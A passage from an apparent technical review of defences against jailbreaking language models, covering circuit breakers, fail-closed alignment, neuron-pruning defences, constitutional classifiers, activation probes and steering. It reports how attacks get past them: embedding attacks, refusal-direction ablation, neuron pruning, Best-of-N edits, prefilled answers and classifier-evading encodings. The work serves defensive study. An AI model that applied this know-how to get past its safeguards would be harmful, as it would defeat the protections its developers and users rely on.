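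To check that the method worked as intended, the researchers gave the trained Llama-3 a prefilled answer containing the opening of a set of drug-making instructions. From the tenth layer on, the direction of its activations diverged sharply from the original model's while it was still processing the prefilled text, before it had generated any text itself.

Zou and colleagues then tested the method on two models with requests from HarmBench. The table shows attack success rates, and its last row averages them over nine attacks and the plain requests.

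| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilled opening | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Changed embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Changed activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

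The results for prefilled openings were especially good, given that refusal training usually does little once an answer has begun. Both models' conversation scores fell by less than 1%. The refusal rate on ordinary chatbot requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

The protection depends on which harmful answers the training set contains. In another experiment, Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, and each model resisted attacks best in its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, generalized to the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

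### Stronger attacks on the embeddings

The low success rates for embedding attacks were surprising because attackers who can change a continuous input without limit had nearly always succeeded in other fields. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the low rates were due to a weak attack rather than a strong defence. They changed the attack in three ways without tuning any settings.

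The original attack took steps proportional to the gradient, and its success depended heavily on the step size. Schwinn and Geisler used only the gradient's sign instead. They also changed the starting point. The original attack began with a row of "x" tokens, and the models would produce the compliant opening that the attack targeted but then write more x's, so the judge found nothing harmful in the answer. Starting from a meaningful sentence fixed this. Together, the changes raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3.

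For the third change, they gave the attack 20 attempts per request, as Schwinn and colleagues had done. This brought the success rate to 100% on both models. The first two changes give a fairer comparison with the original figures because they didn't add attempts. But someone attacking a downloaded model can easily generate 20 answers, so the 100% is realistic for that attacker.

Judging errors probably don't explain the result. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 answers that the judge had marked as harmful and found one mistake, but other answers to the same request were harmful. Among 20 answers marked as safe, they found three harmful ones. The same attack also had a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so the result shows that circuit breakers give little protection against this kind of access, but not that they make models weaker.

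Weight tampering also defeats the method, as Che and colleagues found when they used representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, to suppress hazardous biology knowledge.

### Stronger text attacks

Embedding attacks require the weights, so a company that keeps its weights private could still have relied on circuit breakers if they stopped text attacks. Early evidence suggested that they did. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a generator, a language model trained to write GCG-style suffixes in bulk. With 200 suffixes per request, the generator failed on all 100 requests in the paper's main test of a Llama-2 model with circuit breakers, and succeeded on only 10 of 520 requests from AdvBench. But it had learned from suffixes for the original Llama-2, so these were transfer attacks rather than attacks adapted to the defence.

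GCG, a gradient-search attack, normally maximises the probability of a fixed compliant opening. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) instead maximises the expected harmfulness of the model's own answers, which raised the attack's success rate against Llama-3 with circuit breakers from 2% to 23%. The fixed-opening objective works poorly against this defence because it doesn't measure what follows the opening, and a model with circuit breakers may begin to comply and then break down, often into stuttering repetition.

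In October 2025, the reinforcement-learning attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The attack searches for text prompts and doesn't need to change anything inside the model. Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on a fixed collection of attacks, and argue that such training fails as soon as the attacker adapts. This description fits circuit breakers only loosely, because they train on harmful answers rather than attacks. But the set of answers is also fixed, and the training doesn't search for harmful answers that escape the rerouting.

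Hu and colleagues included Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers in their February 2026 comparison of adversarial training methods. The original model and a version trained with CAT appear here for reference.

| Attack | Original | Circuit breakers | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 3% | 4% |
| PAIR | 30% | 9% | 13% |
| Repeated request | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 99% | 56% | 0% |
| Diffusion prompts | 98% | 92% | 88% |
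| Any attack | 100% | 94% | 88% |

GCG still failed against circuit breakers on nearly every request, much as it had in 2024, but Best-of-N's random edits succeeded on more than half. Schwinn and Geisler had already mentioned in 2024 that outside testers were getting past the defence by separating harmful text with spaces. Circuit breakers made almost no difference against prompts generated by a diffusion model.

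The model complied with 67% of XSTest's harmless prompts, about the same share as the original and far more than the CAT version. Circuit breakers may well cause less over-refusal than adversarial training, but this comparison is poor evidence for it, because their training data included XSTest.

These results cast doubt on the idea that the same training can stop a harmful answer whatever the prompt. A model may be able to write the same harmful answer from activations that differ from those in the training set. *AmpleGCG-Plus* suggests that its few successes occurred because unfamiliar suffixes produced activations that the training never rerouted. This explanation also fits the finding that protection was strongest for the categories of harm used in training, although neither result tests it directly.

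### Fail-closed alignment

In engineering, a system fails closed if a partial failure makes it deny access, as when a door stays locked in a power cut, and fails open if it grants access instead. Coalson and Hong argue that ordinary refusal training produces models that fail open, because removing one direction is often enough to make them comply.

Coalson and Hong observed this during a text attack. They had trained Gemma-2-9B on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, but FlipAttack's scrambled requests still succeeded 82% of the time. The attack reduced activation along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activation as the model wrote its answer lowered the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length instead lowered it only to 80%.

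DeepRefusal trains a model to refuse while one refusal direction is missing. Fail-closed alignment extends this to a growing set of directions:

1. Find a direction whose ablation stops the current model from refusing, using the gradient-based method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Ablate this direction and all those found earlier, at every layer and token, while the model processes harmful requests.
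3. Fine-tune the model to refuse those requests anyway.
4. Return to the first step with the updated model.

Coalson and Hong repeated this for ten rounds. The ablation applies only during training, so the finished model can use all the directions at once. Varying the refusal openings in the training data, the remedy Labunets studied, is also meant to spread refusal over more directions, but indirectly.

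The second step needs some care, because directions that aren't perpendicular interfere with each other. Take the activation (2, 3, 5) and two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Ablating the first gives (0, 3, 5). Ablating the second from that gives (−1.44, 1.08, 5), which once again has a component along the first direction. The method therefore replaces the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space, puts these in the columns of a matrix Q, and removes everything in that space in one operation:

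h′ = h − QQᵀh

In the example, the perpendicular directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the result is (0, 0, 5).

For the third step, Coalson and Hong used 5,000 harmful requests from the circuit-breaker training data, paired with refusals, and 4,700 harmless ones. The loss on a harmful request is the usual −log p(refusal), computed with the directions ablated. On a harmless request, nothing is ablated, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's, which keeps the new model from learning to refuse everything. The original model wrote all the training answers, so the new one didn't have to learn another model's style. Training on ready-made answers gave less protection and caused more over-refusal.

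The next table averages the results over the models tested. The text attacks, run on five models, are GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, FlipAttack, a collection of jailbreaks written by internet users and a set of persuasive rewrites. Over-refusal is the share of 50 XSTest prompts that each of those five models refused. For the last column, Coalson and Hong computed a new refusal direction for each finished model and ablated it. They did this on four of the models, using both averaged and learned directions.

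| Training | Success of text attacks | Over-refusal | Success after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 7.6% | 75.4% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 11.1% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 53.6% | 5.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 40.4% | 11.8% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 38.8% | 22.4% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 20.4% | 2.5% |

Fail-closed training had the lowest success rate for text attacks, but its lead over LAT was only 0.44 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.051). LAT did better on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. The difference in over-refusal is larger and probably matters more in practice. But Coalson and Hong trained their models on the other 200 harmless prompts in XSTest, so that comparison may favor their method.

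Fail-closed training also takes less computation than CAT or LAT. Each training step needs about two forward and two backward passes, compared with 11 of each for the other methods.

FlipAttack still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to the fail-closed Gemma-2-9B, down from 82%, but LAT and DeepRefusal both reduced its success rate to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that a larger model may be better at unscrambling the request. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the attack succeeded only 3% of the time on the even larger Qwen2.5-14B.

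### Ablating the learned directions and finding new ones

To see what the growing set of directions adds, Coalson and Hong trained another copy of Llama-3-8B, ablating only the newest direction in each round. They then ablated each copy's ten directions cumulatively. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 0% to 97% on the copy trained with one ablation at a time, but reached only 1% on the fail-closed copy with all ten directions ablated.

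The contrast is less reassuring than it looks, because ten rounds of fail-closed training prepare a model for this test. In the last round, the model practises refusing with all ten directions ablated, while the other copy never trains with more than one ablated at a time. The 1% is therefore evidence that the training achieved its objective, but it doesn't measure how the model would fare against an attacker who looks for a weakness the training didn't cover.

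The model still refuses without the ten directions, so they can't be the whole mechanism. Directions six to ten were hardly active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds may have led the model to refuse in non-linear ways, which a search for directions would miss.

The first five directions behaved more as intended. Text attacks weakened all of them. AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%, so some of the refusal signal always remained.

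A real attacker would look for new directions in the finished model, which the last column of the table above tests. Averaged over four models, ablating one such direction succeeded 2.5% of the time. But on Llama-3-8B, a direction learned by gradient descent raised the success rate to 17%, far more than ablating all ten training directions. The same attack succeeded 13.5% of the time on the CAT-trained version of that model. Yu and colleagues found CAT much weaker, with ablation succeeding on 36.5% of requests to a CAT-trained Llama-3-8B, so the exact ranking of the defences is uncertain.

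Coalson and Hong ablated the new directions one at a time. An attacker could instead run the first two steps of the defence on the finished model and collect directions until refusal collapsed, but Coalson and Hong don't report testing this.

Prefilled openings exposed a larger weakness in Llama-3-8B. After fail-closed training, they succeeded on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests, even though this model had the lowest average success rate for text attacks, at 0.5%. On Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, they succeeded on at most 5.5%. Refusal spread over many directions can evidently still depend on the first few tokens, and the method does not train the model to recover from a harmful opening.

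After fail-closed training, Best-of-N succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 12% to Gemma-2-2B within 7,200 tries, down from 98% and 82%. Switching off the neurons that respond to harmful requests still worked, but it left the attacker with a less capable model. Reaching an 85% success rate this way reduced accuracy by about 19%, compared with less than 8% on most of the undefended models.

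Coalson and Hong didn't try embedding attacks, fine-tuning, reinforcement-learning attackers or diffusion prompts, and they tested no models trained to reason before answering. The four missing attacks are a serious omission because a low GCG success rate was a poor predictor of how circuit breakers would do against stronger attacks. GCG succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests to the five fail-closed models, about the same as the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-3 with circuit breakers.

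### Spreading refusal over more neurons

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko apply a similar idea to individual neurons. Refusal can depend on a few per cent of a model's neurons, and an attacker with the weights can prune them by setting their weights to zero. The paper's method, ABS-Align, prunes these neurons during training so the model has to learn to refuse without them.

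It first uses a pruning attack called TwinBreak to find the neurons. TwinBreak runs the model on pairs of prompts that are almost identical except that one is harmful and the other isn't. A neuron's score is the average difference in its output:

score = (1/n) Σ | output on harmless prompt i − output on harmful prompt i |

where n is the number of pairs. Because the two prompts in a pair share most of their words and structure, a large difference probably has to do with harm. TwinBreak prunes the top 1% of neurons in the layers it examines, computes the scores again, and repeats this for five rounds.

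ABS-Align ranks all the neurons found in this way. It prunes the highest-scoring ones, trains the model with DPO to prefer refusals, then prunes the next group, repeating until it has pruned them all. At the end, it restores the pruned neurons, so the finished model has both its old refusal mechanism and whatever it learned without them. The training set is small, with 1,000 preference pairs and 1,000 harmless examples.

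The paper includes three white-box attacks: TwinBreak, ablation of the refusal direction, and NeuroStrike, which trains probes on the activations to find neurons to prune. It also tests circuit breakers and DeepRefusal. In the Llama-3-8B results below, the white-box figures are average StrongREJECT scores between 0 and 1, not success rates.

| Test | No defence | Circuit breakers | DeepRefusal | ABS-Align |
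|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinBreak | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| NeuroStrike | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Ablation | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Ten types of rewritten request | 48.3% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 17.8% |
| Over-refusal | 5% | 4% | 48% | 1% |

NeuroStrike was nearly as harmful against circuit breakers as against no defence, while TwinBreak, which also prunes neurons, did badly against them. A defence can therefore look strong or useless depending on how the attacker chooses neurons to prune. The over-refusal figures again favour methods that trained on XSTest. ABS-Align trained on 150 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and kept the other 100 for testing, while circuit breakers trained on all 250.

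ABS-Align gave less protection on some other models. NeuroStrike's score fell from 0.89 to 0.44 on Qwen-3-4B and from 0.79 to 0.37 on Llama-3.2-3B. Rewritten requests still succeeded 13% to 33% of the time across the four models tested. These rewrites were fixed in advance, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who search for prompts.

A comparison on Gemma-2-2B separates the effects of pruning and the extra refusal training. TwinBreak scored 0.71 on the original model and 0.52 after the same DPO training with no pruning. Pruning random neurons during training gave 0.50, pruning all the safety neurons at the start gave 0.38, and pruning them gradually gave 0.23. Choosing safety neurons and pruning them gradually both helped, and together they lowered the score more than the DPO training alone did.

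The paper also tests an attacker who prunes more, by extending TwinBreak from 5 rounds to 15. This raised the attack's score from 0.11 to 0.25 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.13 to 0.29 on Qwen-3-4B, still far below the 0.81 and 0.79 on the undefended models. The attacker has more rounds but still uses TwinBreak, the same method used to choose the neurons for the defence.

The paper doesn't cover fine-tuning attacks, although anyone who can prune a model's neurons can also fine-tune it. Spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't obviously protect against these attacks, because fine-tuning can change all the weights at once and the attacker doesn't need to know where refusal is stored.

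## Filters, internal detectors and control over access

Developers can add protections that don't depend on the model's own refusals, such as running classifiers that read each conversation, attaching detectors to the model's activations, or keeping its weights private. The best filters take little compute and have resisted most human attackers. But filters and detectors only help while the developer controls the computers the model runs on, because anyone with a downloaded copy can run it without them.

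### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads a conversation and estimates whether it contains prohibited content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes using one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer while the model is writing it. Their training data comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that, for example, allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power. Anthropic followed it with a version that needs less computing power.

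According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of that design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request through a long harmless text, where the input classifier missed them, or have the model answer in code words, which a classifier that saw only the answer could not interpret. Both methods can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

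Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it that screens every exchange and passes on only the tenth it flags as suspicious. In the latest version, a probe on the model's activations does this first check.

The researchers paid people to attack each system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the eight questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

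| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but it is less certain that robustness improved. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable and the queries independent, a result at least this favourable to the last system would still occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions changed between rounds.

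The systems differ more clearly in how well they resist universal jailbreaks. Attackers found four methods that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average. They found none for the newest system in about 1,700 hours. They had also found none for the two-classifier system, but experts working outside the bounty programme later succeeded, with substantial effort and automated tools. The newest system may have similar weaknesses that the bounty programme missed.

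Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The drop is much smaller when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the newest one.

### A probe as the first filter

The defender's probe is linear, like the one Collu and colleagues used to speed up a jailbreak search. It reads the activations from all the model's layers and computes a score at every token. A higher score means the conversation looks more harmful so far. The model has already computed these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

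A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so training averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3, and the probe doesn't flag the text.

Another difficulty is that the training labels describe whole conversations, whereas the probe has to judge unfinished ones. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

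exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

where z̄_t is the averaged score at token t and the sum runs over all the tokens in the conversation. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can rate the shared paragraph as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation still costs a lot.

In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The system then combined the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the combined score did better than either score alone, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

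### Filters in use

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. SecurityWeek reports that the company says these classifiers are separate from the model, so a prompt that overcomes the model's refusals must also get past them.

Filters don't protect downloaded weights, because the classifier is a separate program that the provider runs alongside the model. Someone who runs the model on their own server can leave the classifier out. They can also leave out a probe, even if the developer publishes it with the weights.

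Strict filters can also hinder ordinary users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade from Fable 5 shortly after its release, although the model later answered it normally. A refusal rate averaged over all traffic can hide a much higher rate in a field such as biology.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four hosted models by estimating the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but they broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold, but they cover each model's safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to classifiers.

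### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

Anthropic argues that it is much harder for an attacker to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. This is plausible for attackers who learn only whether the service blocked them. A stricter test also gives attackers the detector, so they can use its gradients to search for a prompt.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, ran such a test on their detector, SALO. They first looked for the activations that cause refusal by copying activations from harmful prompts, such as "How to make a bomb?", into matching harmless ones, such as "How to make a cake?", and checking whether the model then refused. Copying from the token just after the harmful word worked best. On Llama-3.2-3B, this caused refusal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the final token, where researchers usually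 look for refusal.

A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix attack can't change the activations of the request it follows. SALO therefore examines the middle layers at every token of the prompt, using small filters that each cover three layers and two to five tokens. It keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt. When Hu, Wang and colleagues averaged the responses instead, detection of AutoDAN prompts on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 100% to zero, because the long jailbreak text diluted the signal.

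SALO was trained on about 5,500 prompts, after those marked as jailbreaks were removed. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each of three detectors caught on Llama-3.1-8B when set to flag 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Detector | Plain requests | Prefilled answers | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction at the last token | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Linear probe | 93.4% | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% |
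| SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100% |

The GCG column fits the earlier finding that a suffix can suppress the refusal direction at the end of a prompt. The signal was evidently still present earlier in the prompt.

For the adaptive test, Hu, Wang and colleagues gave GCG a second objective:

L = −log p(compliant opening) + 5 × SALO's score

The score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely the prompt is to be harmful. On 70 requests to Qwen2.5-7B, SALO's detection rate fell from 98.6% with ordinary GCG to 84.3% in the adaptive test. The share of prompts that produced harmful answers, whether or not SALO caught them, also fell from 25.7% to 7%. Many of the optimised suffixes confused the model so much that it answered a different question. One harmful answer escaped detection in each test (1.4% of requests). In the adaptive test, it was a review of a product the user had never tried.

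The result is encouraging, but the attack was fairly weak. It ran for 50 rounds of 512 candidates, a tenth of the number in GCG's original settings, and tried only one weight for the detector. A smaller weight might have preserved more of the harmful requests while still evading SALO. The argument about suffixes also doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites the request or puts text in front of it. Hu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SALO may miss encoded requests if the model itself doesn't recognise them as harmful.

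Attackers have defeated other activation detectors by optimising prompts against them.

### Changing activations to restore refusal

A defender can also change the activations, using the same kind of operation that attackers use to suppress refusal. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and can convert the list back into an activation. The numbers, called features, are usually easier to interpret than the original activations.

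Their method, CC-Delta, compares how the model represents the same request with and without a jailbreak wrapped around it. For each feature, it computes

d = (mean over the request's tokens alone) − (mean over the same tokens inside the jailbreak)

A statistical test selects the features that shift consistently across 2,020 pairs of prompts. While the model runs, the method adds back each selected feature's average shift, multiplied by an adjustable strength. If a feature averages 3 for plain requests and 1 for the same requests inside a jailbreak, the method adds 2 times that strength.

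Turning features back into activations is linear apart from a constant, so the change amounts to adding one fixed vector, as in ordinary steering. The method uses the autoencoder only to choose that vector, so the model runs without an extra network. Anyone with the weights can leave the vector out or subtract it.

Assogba and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion weights against 13 text attacks, including PAIR. On all four, CC-Delta gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than adding an ordinary steering vector, and the advantage held for types of attack absent from its training. Latent adversarial training reached higher safety on three of the models. Stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions in general.

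Circuit breakers did badly in this comparison, partly because of how Assogba and colleagues measured usefulness. One of their three measures was how fluently the model answered harmful requests, and circuit breakers are designed to disrupt those answers. None of the 13 attacks used gradients, so the study doesn't show how CC-Delta would do against white-box prompt search.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested a similar defence against GCG. Their defence, which they call a gate, combines a detector with steering. A linear probe scores each prompt once. If the score is high enough, the gate adds the refusal direction to the outputs of the attention heads in eight layers throughout the answer.

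On Mistral-7B, the gate cut GCG's success rate from 43.3% to 18.7% over three runs with 100 requests each. With a second judge, from another model family, the rate fell from 17.7% to 3.7%.

Bosco and Srinivasan then optimised the suffixes on a copy of the model with steering always on. They give the main judge's score for only one run, in which these suffixes succeeded against the real gate 44.0% of the time, about the same as on the unprotected model. They think the main judge mistook compliant openings for harmful answers. But the second judge's figure also rose, from 3.7% to 15.3% over three runs, so most of the protection disappeared on that measure too.

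The detector was the weak part because the new suffixes lowered its scores, so the gate steered fewer layers. With steering always on, the second judge counted only 2.3% of attacks as successful, but the model refused 69% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that the gate did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. A developer with a good detector therefore gains little from adding steering.

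### What closed weights protect against

Customers of a hosted service can't reach the model's embeddings or activations, so closed weights block internal perturbation. They also block weight tampering, unless the company sells fine-tuning. Attackers also lack the gradients used in the adaptive tests of SALO and the Mistral gate.

Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't stop attackers from developing prompts on open models and using them against it. Such prompts transfer unreliably, and the provider's filters also screen them, but an attacker can prepare many candidates in private and send only the most promising.

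Weight theft would remove most of this protection. A thief with suitable hardware could run the model without filters and fine-tune away its refusals, and the company could not recall the copy. The thief could also use the copy to find jailbreak prompts for the hosted service, which would work equally well there because the model is the same. The service's filters could still block these prompts, unless the thief had also stolen the filters and could optimise against them.

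### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The developer of an open-weight model has already given everyone the access that a thief would gain. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models, for FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three simple attacks overcame nearly all of these refusals.

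| Attack | Success | Time to prepare | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes | The prompt |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The prompt and the system message |
| Prefilled answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes | The prompt, the system message and the start of the answer |

The testers used DeepSeek's own hosted service, not the weights. Text prompts alone succeeded so often against this model that white-box access could hardly have raised the success rate. FAR.AI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and found the same weakness to prefill.

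The jailbroken DeepSeek model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The most successful attack was a text that someone had posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. DeepSeek could block that text on its own service, but it can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

### What testers can see

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside testers should have white-box access. Testers who can send only text may miss prompts that a later attacker finds. Testers with the weights can also check whether a safeguard has removed dangerous knowledge or only hidden it, and measure what someone who stole the weights could do. Che and colleagues' tampering experiments support part of this argument.

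A company worried that additional copies of the weights could leak could run the testers' experiments on its own servers. Even if its customers can't carry out internal attacks, the results help show what a thief could do with the weights and are relevant to any decision to release them.

Evaluators can test a model's safeguards without access to its weights. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, American and British government testers evaluated several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Testing successive versions lets evaluators check whether a fix has worked. To find out what a model would do if someone stole its weights, they also need to test it without the classifiers.
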